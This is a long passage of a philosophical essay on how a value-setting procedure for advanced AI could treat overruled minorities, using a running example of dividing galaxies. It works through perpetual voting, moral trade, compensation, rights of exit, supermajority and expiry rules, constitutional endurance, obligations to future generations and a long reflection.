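One reason to disregard the sect's objection doesn't depend on calling its faith false. A second sect could have a different law and the same view of tolerance. If the first sect's objection can stop a proposal, so can the second's, and no proposal can satisfy both. Each sect could accept a rule that ignores demands to control others, because that rule also protects it from its rival. This argument won't persuade a sect that expects to win a fight, or one that would rather have no AI than share the world, but it gives everyone else a reason that doesn't favour their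 own religion.

The sect may have a different complaint, that life alongside so much freedom will draw its children away. The complaint concerns the members' own families, so it has to be considered under Scanlon's test, and it doesn't require anyone else to live by the sect's law. But the children may one day want to leave. Under Cederborg's rule, the parents' wish to keep a child in the faith and an outsider's wish to let the child see other ways of life can both count as concern for the child's well-being. The rule then allows both preferences, and the procedure still has to decide between them.

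## What people who are overruled can keep

Suppose the procedure has weighed every objection, found none decisive, and chosen human culture (B) for all the galaxies. The 20 members of group 3, who wanted the galaxies left wild, get their worst outcome. The winners could still leave them a share of the galaxies, compensate them for their loss, or let them live apart under their own rules. But the winners might say they owed each member of group 3 only an equal vote, which each of them had.

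### Losing every time

In most democracies, people who lose one vote can hope to win another, but a persistent minority can't. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly vote on white supremacy. All the white voters vote for it, all the black voters vote against it, and nobody expects this to change. Each black voter clearly has a complaint, even though the votes have equal weight.

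The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that the complaint is about power. Members of the majority can count on many others to vote as they do, and he thinks this "power of numbers" gives each of them more power than each member of the minority. Political equality may therefore require departures from majority rule, such as a federal system.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that a person's power depends on what would happen if that person alone acted differently. If one white voter had voted no, white supremacy would still have passed, just as it would if one black voter had voted yes. We could find a difference between the two voters' power only by assuming that whatever changed the white voter's mind also changed the minds of the others. They compare this to Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows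 his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

If they are right, the black voters' complaint must be about something else, such as oppression or having their wishes ignored. Group 3 can't claim to be oppressed by what happens in galaxies that nobody will visit. Abizadeh's theory wouldn't help group 3 either, because he limits persistent minorities to groups with a common social position, such as a language or race. He doesn't want to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for being unpopular, and the members of group 3 share only an unpopular opinion. Group 3's best argument is that the decision is permanent and that the winners could give it something while giving up little themselves.

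Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, proposes frequent referendums instead of limits on majorities, because people belong to many groups at once and someone who loses on one question will win on another. This is a good answer for a country that votes on many subjects every year, but it doesn't help people who lose a single vote about the whole future.

Protecting minorities can also go too far. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes protections for individual rights, such as the American Bill of Rights, from rules that protect the interests of a legislative minority or of powerful groups such as the military. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts that democracy needs some limits on majorities but objects to designs that let a partisan minority thwart or rule over them. A veto would let the 20 people in group 3 decide what happens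 to every galaxy, while a share would give them control over only some.

### Taking turns

When a group makes many decisions, it can keep a record of who has already won. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) studies voting rules of this kind, partly because people who lose every vote may stop taking part. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, give the example of eight friends who eat out together every week. Five always want pizza and three always want curry, so majority voting would send them for pizza every time. Under a rule proposed by Lackner, each person's vote has a weight of

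1 / (1 + s),

where s is the number of times that person has already got their way. The friends then have pizza five times and curry three times in every eight weeks.

The hundred people could use this rule to decide on one galaxy at a time. If everyone supports only their favourite use, the first five decisions go as follows.

| Galaxy | Group 1's total weight | Group 2's total weight | Group 3's total weight | Result |
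|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 35 | 20 | A: new happy minds |
| Second | 22.5 | 35 | 20 | B: human culture |
| Third | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20 | A: new happy minds |
| Fourth | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | C: left wild |
| Fifth | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | B: human culture |

After 20 galaxies have been assigned, nine have gone to new minds, seven have gone to human culture, and four remain wild. This exactly matches the share of the population that favors each use. If each galaxy had gone to the use with the most votes, all 20 would have gone to new minds.

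Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that always siding with whoever has lost most often can leave someone losing half the time, even if no two people ever clash more than once. A gentler rule raises a person's weight by a small fixed percentage after each loss and picks the option that adds least to the group's total weight. If clashes are rare, each person loses only a small fraction of the decisions under this rule. But no rule can do this for two people who always want opposite things, because one of them must lose at least half the time.

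People who disagree about the galaxies are in that position. Taking turns can give them proportional results, but they would still lose often, so they might as well divide the galaxies at the start and let each group decide what to do with its share.

### Trading shares

If there are 1,000 galaxies, group 1 gets 450, group 2 gets 350 and group 3 gets 200. The procedure requires only a count of people, not a measure of how strongly they feel. But giving each person an equal share of every kind of galaxy doesn't account for people wanting different kinds, as they may.

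Suppose 100 of the galaxies are unusually beautiful. Group 3 values leaving one of these wild as much as leaving ten ordinary ones, while group 1 cares only about how many minds it can create and finds all galaxies equally suitable. Group 3 starts with 20 beautiful galaxies and 180 ordinary ones, worth 380 units to it. Group 1 starts with 45 beautiful galaxies and 405 ordinary ones. If group 3 trades two ordinary galaxies for each of group 1's beautiful ones, it ends up with 65 beautiful and 90 ordinary, worth 740 units to it, and group 1 ends up with 495 galaxies instead of 450.

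In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul agrees to become vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then value the original plan the same as a $500 gift to their own side, while the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam. Both gain if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much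 good as a dollar for their campaign.

Such deals need two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet, which she could check, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. Contracts can help with the first but not the second. The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behaviour, as when someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Fixed shares make it clearer what each side could do without a deal, but group 1 could still pretend to love beautiful galaxies to get more out of one.

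Ord also points out that a trade can make the world worse in the view of people who had no part in it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part.

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found that large majorities were open to moral trades like Rebecca and Christopher's, including trades between opponents on abortion. But people with stronger views were less willing, and most dissenters in a value-setting procedure would have strong views. The survey also asked about donations, which people can make again next year.

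### When trade works

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill proposed a trade in which most people keep the Milky Way and a minority uses the other galaxies to create as much happiness as possible. This works because the majority wants a particular place and is easy to satisfy, while the minority cares only about the quantity of happiness.

Trade can also work if the same resources serve two purposes. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that have both. In the table's invented example, two equally large groups each start with half of each of 1,000 galaxies. A score of 1 means a group gets everything it wants.

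| The two groups' aims | Scores before trade | Scores after trade |
|---|---|---|
| One wants only the Milky Way, and the other wants as many galaxies as possible | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.999 |
| One wants bliss and the other wisdom, and a society with both is worth 0.8 to each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Each wants as many galaxies as possible for its own kind of mind and sees no value in the other's | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

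Trade fails in the last case because both groups' values are linear in the same resource, meaning each additional galaxy matters as much to them as the one before. Any galaxy one group gains is an equal loss to the other. Similar values can make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

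Wealth could make linear values more common, because very rich people may spend mainly on things they can never have enough of, such as monuments to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, altruists will make up about one in a hundred people with roughly linear values. The altruists would then have to share the remaining galaxies with many people who want them for other reasons.

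The timing of a deal therefore matters. People who need food, housing and medicine today might give up their claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life. Once they have that life, they may want the galaxies too. An early deal leaves more for people with linear values, but it takes advantage of other people's poverty.

Shares have other limits. Owners may threaten one another, free-ride on things that everyone values, or use their galaxies for cruelty, so the procedure still needs rules that apply to everybody. Some questions also can't be divided, such as whether AIs may ever hold political power on Earth.

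### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes a broader version of the same idea. He wants developers to align artificial general intelligence to a process that responds to everything each person values and how much they value it. Under such a process, 51% of people couldn't take everything, and even a very unusual value would get some place in the future. John also sees this as a hedge against moral error. If a few possible futures are vastly better than the rest, a process that makes room for everyone's values has a good chance of including some of what makes them better, which a dictator or a simple majority might exclude altogether.

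Moorhouse objected that this definition makes deep democracy good almost automatically, since few people would oppose a process that captures what everyone cares about. The difficult choices are in specifying the process. When Tom and Lena divided 1,000 galaxies, for example, every method responded to both people's preferences, but Tom's share ranged from a quarter of one galaxy to 382 galaxies, depending on the method.

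Moorhouse also doubted that anyone should set up a single central process. He argued that markets already respond in detail to what people want, and that redistributing wealth could give more influence to people who have little. He thought a world where an AI held power over everyone was less likely to be legitimate than one where nobody did, even if the AI followed a democratic process.

John agreed that trade is a good way to respond to people's values if they start out roughly equal in wealth. The two positions are then fairly close, since equal shares followed by trade would give both sides much of what they want. But a market can't assign the initial shares. A central decision has to do that and settle who counts as a person with a share.

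### Compensation that people only could receive

When people can't divide something, the winners might pay the losers. Economists often use a test that resembles this but requires no payment. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. John Hicks defended a similar test, under which a change is an improvement if the losers could not profitably pay the winners to give it up.

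Suppose a reservoir would bring a city $100 million of benefits but flood a valley, costing its farmers $60 million. The reservoir passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the city could pay the farmers $60 million and still keep $40 million. It passes even if the city doesn't pay and the farmers lose $60 million, but it is a Pareto improvement only if the city pays them.

Kaldor thought that economists could say whether compensation was possible, but that whether to pay it was a political question. In practice, this makes it easy to call a policy efficient and forget the people who lost by it. Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that a change can pass Kaldor's test and that, once the change is made, reversing it can pass too. And if economists measure losses by what people could pay to avoid them, poor people's losses count for less.

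Defenders of the test sometimes argue that people who lose from one policy will gain from others, so nearly everyone comes out ahead over time. Like the case for frequent referendums, this defence doesn't apply to a single permanent decision. If groups 1 and 2 could have compensated group 3 for losing the wild galaxies but chose not to, no later decision would make up for group 3's loss.

People who want a forest preserved do sometimes pay those who would otherwise gain from clearing it. Pelc describes a 1987 deal in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar deals have followed. Norway and other countries also pay into the Amazon Fund to reduce deforestation in Brazil. For the galaxies, groups 1 and 2 might offer group 3 large nature reserves on Earth.

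Such an offer can fail for several reasons. One is that some members of group 3 may see it as a bribe. In Pelc's survey, discomfort with putting a price on beliefs was the second most common worry about moral trade, after doubts about whether the other side would keep its word. Pelc expected that telling people American legislators trade votes would make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing to take part.

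Sometimes those who lose can't be compensated. If the hundred people leave the galaxies wild, the happy minds of option A will never exist to receive compensation. If people destroy a species, paying its admirers does nothing for the animals.

Compensating people for a permanent loss also raises the question of when to pay. If the winners pay once, the dissenters' descendants might have nothing left after a few generations. The winners could instead promise to pay every year, but they would control the galaxies and might later stop. If the procedure makes the winners' gains permanent, it should make the payments equally hard to cancel. Even then, compensation works best for losses of things people use, such as land and income, and much less well for people who believe the winners are doing something wrong.

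### A right to leave

People who can't accept the winners' way of life might be content to live apart from it. The philosopher Robert Nozick developed this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one kind of life could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, so he looked for a society where people could try many kinds.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment. You can imagine any world and live in it, but everyone you imagine can do the same, and can leave yours for one they prefer. A world lasts only if none of its members would rather live in another that they can imagine, so you can't keep people on bad terms. His real-world version is a minimal state in which people can found, join and leave communities. A community may have strict rules, such as a ban on private property, as long as its members joined voluntarily.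 Bader (2026), in *How to understand the concept of liberal utopia*, presents this as a positive vision for liberalism, which critics often accuse of wanting only to limit the state.

Chandran Kukathas relies even more heavily on exit in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compares a free society to a group of islands in a sea of toleration. The communities need not be liberal, democratic or kind, and outsiders should generally leave them alone. Members must be free to leave, but Kukathas thinks they can have that freedom even if they would lose a great deal by leaving.

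Leaving a group can mean giving up any share of its property. People in that position are free to leave only in the sense that nobody physically stops them. In Manitoba, a colony of Hutterites, a Christian group whose members hold property in common, expelled several men after the men joined another church. They asked for a share of the colony's assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1970 that they were entitled to nothing.

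*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) applies Nozick's framework to a world with advanced AI. It classifies possible worlds by how well communities keep their own cultures and how easily people and ideas move between them. Nozick's ideal requires plenty of both, and AI could threaten either. An aggressive culture could use personalised propaganda to absorb all the others, or a frightened one could use AI to screen every message from outside and stop its members from leaving.

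In a section of the essay, Aaron Aggarwal argues that it is hard to protect a community from a hostile culture without trapping its members, because the same defences do both. It is an open question whether a defence could block manipulation and still let ordinary ideas and travellers through. The essay also notes that people need somewhere to go. Existing states own nearly all the land on Earth, so dissatisfied people can seldom found a new community.

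Space would provide room for different ways of life, but distance could keep people from moving between them. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so nobody born there could move to the Milky Way within a human lifetime. If the procedure gives each galaxy to one way of life, people who want a different one will have no practical way to leave. A right to leave would require several ways of life within each galaxy, or at least within reach of one another.

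### Children, captives and objectors

Children don't choose the community they are born into. Nozick recognized that children need to learn about other ways of life, but that their community may consider it important that they don't. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, partly to protect the Amish way of life. A child who leaves school at 14 can still leave the community as an adult, but will know less about where to go and have fewer ways to earn a living there.

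An outside authority could give every child a basic education, a private meeting with someone from outside the community, and enough money to start again elsewhere. The strict sect in the earlier example would see this as an attempt to take its children. It would be partly right, since some children would leave who would otherwise have stayed. But without such help, the parents' right to live apart would depend on denying the same right to their children.

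Advanced AI further weakens the protection that a right to leave provides. Ramsahoye warns that a state could manufacture members whose values suit it, so they never want to leave. The right to leave would not protect these members, and their staying would be no evidence that the community treated them well. A procedure that relies on exit therefore has to limit how communities may design new minds, even if every existing member approves of the design.

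Adults can also be unable to leave a community that harms them. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that women in strict patriarchal communities often have the most reason to leave and the least ability to, because they have less education and money and may have married young. A digital mind that runs on its owner's computer would have even less chance of escape. Kukathas accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, because he thinks a central power strong enough to prevent this would be more dangerous. His worry is serious, because governments often persecute unpopular minorities in the name of protecting people. But his position leaves the victims of these communities unprotected so that everyone else is safer from the state.

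Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. Somebody then has to decide when a community has gone too far, and nobody can leave the jurisdiction of whoever decides. People in the framework will disagree about these limits just as they disagreed about the galaxies, so the procedure has to set the limits for everyone.

Exit doesn't help people who object to what others do, wherever they do it. Nozick divided utopians into those who want their ideal community to exist somewhere, those who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and those who would force everyone to live in it. His framework can satisfy the first group and lets the second try, but it can't allow the third to use force.

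A member of group 3 could belong to any of these types. Someone who wants wild galaxies to exist can be happy with 200 of them and might buy more. Someone who thinks it wrong to put new minds in any galaxy will see a continuing disaster in the other 800, or at least in those that group 1 uses. Pelc argues that moral preferences are usually like the second person's to some degree, because people with moral convictions would rather everyone shared them, however good the available trades. A share or a separate community can bring the outcome closer to what dissenters want, but rarely satisfies them fully.

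The framework should not treat everyone who objects to a distant community's practices as intolerant. Someone who objects to slavery there has a good reason to interfere, because the slaves would object too. The case for interfering depends on what happens to the slaves and would be just as strong if no outsider knew about them. If a distant community has no victims, outsiders can try to persuade its members to stop or pay them to, but disapproval does not entitle outsiders to control the community.

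People who want to control everyone may still accept such a framework as a truce. Ramsahoye suggests that an expansionist culture might prefer a secure territory of its own to a war it could lose. Its promise might be insincere, though, and the truce would last only while defence was stronger than attack. If attack became stronger, Ramsahoye would exclude such cultures and even considers eliminating them. Their members would then lose the protection the framework was meant to give dissenters.

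## Keeping a lasting decision open to change

Shares, payments and separate communities can soften a decision for the people it overrules, but somebody has to set the terms of these arrangements and may get them wrong. A procedure can limit the damage by settling less at the start or by letting people revise earlier decisions. Both methods take time, during which people's power and preferences will change.

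### Leaving disputed matters alone

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky later explained that where these wishes conflict, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide for people. This works well in Arbital's example of pizza toppings, because people can choose their own.

It works less well for the galaxies, because the others can't have what one group takes. If the AI does nothing, the first group with fast enough spacecraft will take them, and if it stops everyone, the galaxies stay wild, as group 3 wanted. A comment on Arbital's article imagines someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to treat everybody decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally or do nothing, and people could justifiably object to either.

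Stopping everyone is easier to defend if it is temporary. If the hundred people wait a century and then choose new minds (option A), groups 1 and 2 lose a century of use and any galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach in that time. If they create the new minds straight away, group 3 can't get its wild galaxies back unless someone removes the inhabitants. Waiting therefore favours group 3, but it leaves the other groups most of what they want as long as the wait ends.

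Yudkowsky soon worried about a similar problem in his own scheme. If changing the initial rules takes very wide agreement, the programmers' first attempt could last indefinitely. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on removing it. He therefore thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure.

He also wanted to avoid starting with irreversible steps. People who decide collectively can later vote to let an AI grant each individual's wishes separately. If the AI starts that way, no collective decision can undo it. For example, an AI that followed only the wishes of a six-month-old might produce a powerful being that never grew up, since babies don't wish to become adults.

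But a majority that can change any rule can also prevent later changes. If 80 of the hundred people vote to remove the other 20's standing, those 20 can't vote to restore it. The procedure needs rules about how large a majority each kind of change requires.

### Simple majorities and supermajorities

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority voting is the only rule with these four properties:

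- It gives a result for every possible set of votes, though the result may be a tie.
- It treats all voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
- It treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to support, so if an option is tied or winning and one more person switches to it, it wins.

To see why, suppose a hundred people vote and nobody abstains. Only the count matters, because the rule treats voters alike. A 50–50 split must be a tie, because if everyone switched sides, the count would stay the same but the result would have to reverse. If one person then switches sides, the option they join wins, and it keeps winning as it gains more support.

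A rule that requires two thirds for any change lacks the third property. Among a hundred voters, a new option needs 67 votes, so 34 voters can keep the status quo. The difference can be far larger when several bodies must agree. Thirteen of the fifty American states can block an amendment to the US Constitution, and some states have very few people. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports that Justice Antonin Scalia, who thought amending the Constitution should be hard, "but not that hard", once calculated that less than 2% of the population could prevent an amendment.

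Requiring a supermajority has an advantage when people can keep voting, because it can stop a majority cycle. The table shows what would replace each of the three original uses of the galaxies if people could vote again.

| Current use | Replacement under simple majority | Replacement under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: new happy minds | C, by 55 to 45 | None |
| B: human culture | A, by 65 to 35 | None |
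| C: left wild | B, by 80 to 20 | B, by 80 to 20 |

With simple majorities, the hundred people could keep replacing one use with another forever. Requiring more than two thirds of the vote prevents such a cycle among any three options. Each person's ranking can support at most two of the three changes in a cycle, so the shares of people supporting each change add up to at most 200% and can't all exceed two thirds. By the same reasoning, ruling out every possible cycle among ten options requires more than 90% of the vote.

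But the starting point then matters a great deal. If the galaxies start out wild, either human culture or the compromise, option D, could replace them with 80 votes. If someone proposes human culture first, D can never replace it, because only 65 people prefer D. The two-thirds rule also doesn't protect group 3 once D is in place. Option E takes away most of the wild galaxies, and 80 people prefer it to D, so only a threshold above 80% would stop them.

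May's third property makes most sense when people can undo either choice equally easily. If they can undo only one, they have good reason to require more support for the irreversible one. For example, the hundred people could require a simple majority to keep the galaxies wild for another 20 years, but 90% to settle them permanently. Group 3 could then block settlement at every vote, making the delay permanent. The threshold could instead fall over time, say from 90% to two thirds over a century. That would give group 3 time to negotiate a share without giving it a lasting veto, although the other groups could wait for the threshold to fall instead of negotiating.

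Somebody also has to decide which steps count as irreversible. A delay is irreversible for anyone who dies before it ends.

### Expiry dates and decisions in stages

A procedure can require people to decide more than once instead of requiring a larger majority. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could also depend on how much computing has taken place, since AI could fit a great deal of change into one year. The essay particularly recommends temporary rules for the rights of AIs and the use of space, because nobody yet knows enough to settle these questions well.

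One historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Countries began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

When people can't agree on changing a law, an ordinary amendment rule keeps the old law in force. If the law has an expiry date, people who prefer having no law can win by refusing to renew it. For example, if a treaty kept everyone out of distant galaxies for 20 years, whoever had the fastest spacecraft in the twentieth year would have a strong reason to block renewal. A safer treaty would require a review after 20 years but keep the old terms in force until people agreed on new ones. That arrangement favours the status quo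 again, so the best default depends on whether a bad rule or no rule would do more lasting harm.

Rules can also take effect automatically when a specified event occurs. Forethought suggests limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept such limits more readily while that point seems remote and few of them know who would lose.

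Some national constitutions use delay in a similar way. Greece's parliament needs a two-thirds majority to change the electoral system for the next election. A change passed by a smaller majority applies only from the election after that, when it is harder to predict who will benefit (Tsebelis, 2021, *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*). France, by contrast, sets its electoral system by ordinary law, and it switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986.

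In Norway, politicians must propose a constitutional amendment shortly after one general election and can vote on it only after the next, so voters can choose a new parliament in between. A value-setting procedure could similarly let one generation propose a use for the galaxies and the next decide. The second generation could reject the proposal, though the education it received from the first might influence its decision.

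### What constitutions suggest

National constitutions are probably the closest we have to a test of long-lasting rules, and most do not last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) put the average lifespan since 1789 at 17 years. Of roughly 900 national constitutions, 14 have reached the age of 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), although many of the others were written less than a century ago.

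Wars, other crises and ambitious leaders endanger constitutions, but design also affects how long they last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) finds that constitutions tend to last longer if they are flexible, specific and inclusive. Ginsburg and Melton credit flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, which turned 200 in 2014. They argue that people will replace a constitution that can't adjust.

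Researchers disagree about how much a constitution's formal amendment rules affect how often it is amended. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 constitutions. They found that the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution, which they treated as a measure of "amendment culture", was a better predictor of amendments than the formal rules were. Tsebelis objects that their data include dictatorships, which may ignore their constitutions, and that a country's past amendment rate partly reflects its past rules.

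Tsebelis studied 94 democracies and measured the strictness of their amendment rules mainly by adding up the majorities that an amendment needs. Greece, for example, requires three fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the next, or 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The average democracy scored 0.88 and passed amendments in about 28% of its democratic years. Countries with stricter rules amended less often, with frequency falling by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of strictness. Countries with easy rules varied widely in how often they amended, since people who can change a constitution don't always want to.

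A value-setting procedure could therefore have an easy amendment rule that hardly anyone used. More importantly, people who dislike a rigid constitution can replace it, whereas a superintelligence might prevent them from replacing its rules. Flexibility helps a constitution survive, but an AI could keep even a bad rule in force as long as it held power. The reason to make a value-setting procedure flexible is that people may have no other way to correct it.

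### When the bargain takes place

A procedure can give different results at different times even if its rules never change. People who would now give up distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life may want the galaxies too once they are rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a Nash bargain struck now could therefore differ greatly from one struck later.

Suppose Rosa is poor and Karl is rich, and they have 1,000 galaxies to divide. A comfortable life is worth 900 units to Rosa, and each galaxy is worth one unit to either of them. Karl can give Rosa a comfortable life at almost no cost to himself, but without a deal she gets neither that nor any galaxies, and Karl gets no galaxies. If Rosa receives g galaxies, the product of their gains is

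(900 + g) × (1,000 − g),

which is highest when g is 50. Now suppose they wait until general prosperity has given Rosa a comfortable life anyway. It is then part of her baseline, and the product becomes g × (1,000 − g), which is highest when g is 500.

| Time of the bargain | Rosa's galaxies | Karl's galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| While Rosa is poor | 50 | 950 |
| After Rosa is comfortable | 500 | 500 |

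Rosa values galaxies just as much in both cases. Karl has a reason to hurry, and Rosa has a reason to wait if she can bear her poverty long enough. A procedure could remove this advantage by guaranteeing everyone a decent life before bargaining over the distant future begins.

Waiting also changes who has influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about the far future as much as the present may save more and have more children, so their values could gradually spread. If bargaining power depended on wealth, these people would gain from delay. If two groups start equally rich and one's wealth grows by 5% a year while the other's grows by 2%, the first will be about 18 times richer after a century.

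Even when everyone has an equal vote, the date of the decision can affect its outcome. If group 1 in the galaxies example grew by 2% a year, the other two groups grew by 1%, and children shared their parents' views, group 1 would become a majority after 21 years. Whoever sets the date can therefore have power over the outcome, much as someone who sets the order of votes can. The designers could limit this power by fixing the date before anyone can predict whom it will favour, or by holding several decisions at different times, each controlling only part of the galaxies.

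### Binding people who are not yet born

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and ordinary law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation." He took the figure from mortality tables, which implied that most adults alive when a law passed would be dead by the time it expired. The United States Constitution has instead lasted since 1789 and is the world's oldest, according to the Illinois News Bureau.

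Madison replied in 1790 that the living inherit improvements as well as laws from the dead, and may fairly inherit some of the debts that paid for those improvements. He also feared violent struggles whenever all the laws were about to lapse. And if people could be bound only by laws they had expressly accepted, each person who came of age would have to approve every law, which would again give everyone a veto. Madison thought people tacitly consent to a law when they live under it without repealing it. This argument depends on their being able to repeal the law, so it can't justify lock-in.

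A different reply is that later people can choose only if earlier people leave them the means. A generation can't hold a vote without rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and it would struggle to agree on such rules from nothing. Even Jefferson's proposal that all laws expire after 19 years would bind later generations, because that rule would have to outlast the laws it applied to.

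This reply supports binding people to rules that protect their ability to choose, such as a ban on abolishing elections. It offers much less support for permanently choosing human culture for every galaxy. The distinction is not always clear, because people disagree about which rights they need in order to choose freely. Yudkowsky expected that humanity might eventually adopt a bill of rights and forbid its descendants from ever changing it. He refused to write one himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

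### Approval that the procedure creates

Future people can't object today, so a procedure might be designed to reach a result they will approve of later. But the procedure will influence their education, their society, and perhaps the design of their minds. The hundred people could choose to fill the galaxies with new minds, who will be glad to exist, or to leave the galaxies wild, with nobody living there to object. Either choice could therefore appear successful afterwards.

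Suppose a procedure has shaped people so thoroughly that they would approve of an outcome with 99% probability if it were good for them and 97% if it were bad. If we start out thinking the outcome is equally likely to be good or bad, one person's approval should raise our confidence that it is good only from 50% to 50.5%. An objection is three times as likely if the outcome is bad, so one objection should raise our confidence that it is bad from 50% to 75%. When a procedure shapes its own population, we should therefore take rare objections more seriously than widespread approval.

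Even this protection disappears if the procedure can prevent objections altogether. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy their servitude, even if that servitude is bad. Past victims of discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Minds designed without the wish to object couldn't do this, just as chickens in factory farms can't.

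Predicting the opinions of later people doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital notes that an AI can't simply defer to what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because its own actions will affect those opinions. It could predict what people would think if it did nothing, but by then they might have accidentally altered their brains to be permanently blissful.

It would also be a mistake to reject every future that horrifies people now. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to such marriages.

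People's horror at an outcome now and their contentment with it later are both unreliable evidence of whether it is good, so a procedure needs evidence from people it has influenced in different ways. It could let communities educate their children differently from one another, preserve the arguments for rejected options, and forbid anyone to design minds that can't object. If people from very different backgrounds still approved of the decision after hearing those arguments, their approval would be stronger evidence that it was good.

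### A long reflection

One way to apply these ideas is to postpone every irreversible decision about values until people have thought much longer. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord call this the long reflection. In his essay on viatopia for Forethought, MacAskill describes it as a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what makes a good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. Yudkowsky likewise saw his scheme as a way to give humanity time to mature, with people taking over by direct vote as they became wiser.

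Whether to wait depends on how much people would learn and what might go wrong meanwhile. Suppose a decision today has a 40% chance of being good, and reflection would raise that to 80%. Suppose also that each year of waiting brings a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe or a seizure of power that ends the process. If reflection takes a century, the chance of reaching a good decision is 0.8 × 0.999^100, or about 72%. If it takes a thousand years, the chance falls to about 29%, which is worse than deciding today. Reflection therefore needs either very low risks or fairly quick progress.

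Keeping a lasting decision open need not delay everything. People could go on curing diseases and ending poverty while leaving distant galaxies alone. But they would have to stop anyone from acting early, and rival countries may each fear that the other will secretly race ahead. Forethought is somewhat hopeful that the United States and China could slow AI development together, because few leaders want change so fast that it threatens their own position, and each country would probably find out if the other cheated.

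Somebody also has to govern while the reflection continues. Forethought expects that the company, country or group of countries that builds superintelligence will have to decide whom the AI obeys, and could become something like a world government. The essay therefore favours a project shared among countries, or one in a single country with power widely spread. Either would make abuse harder, but any authority strong enough to keep everyone else out of the galaxies could also take them for itself. Its leaders might never declare the reflection finished, and an expiry date on their powers would help only if other people could still enforce it.

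In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) responds to MacAskill's claim that if some values are going to be locked in, they should be open-minded and exploratory, and that removing the risk of lock-in would be better still. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement are acting as partial legislators for humanity without the consent of the living or the unborn. He draws on Kukathas's view that people's basic interest is in not being forced to act against their conscience. Someone who believes scripture has already settled moral questions may find a society devoted to moral exploration repugnant, and Schliesser expects such people to resist.

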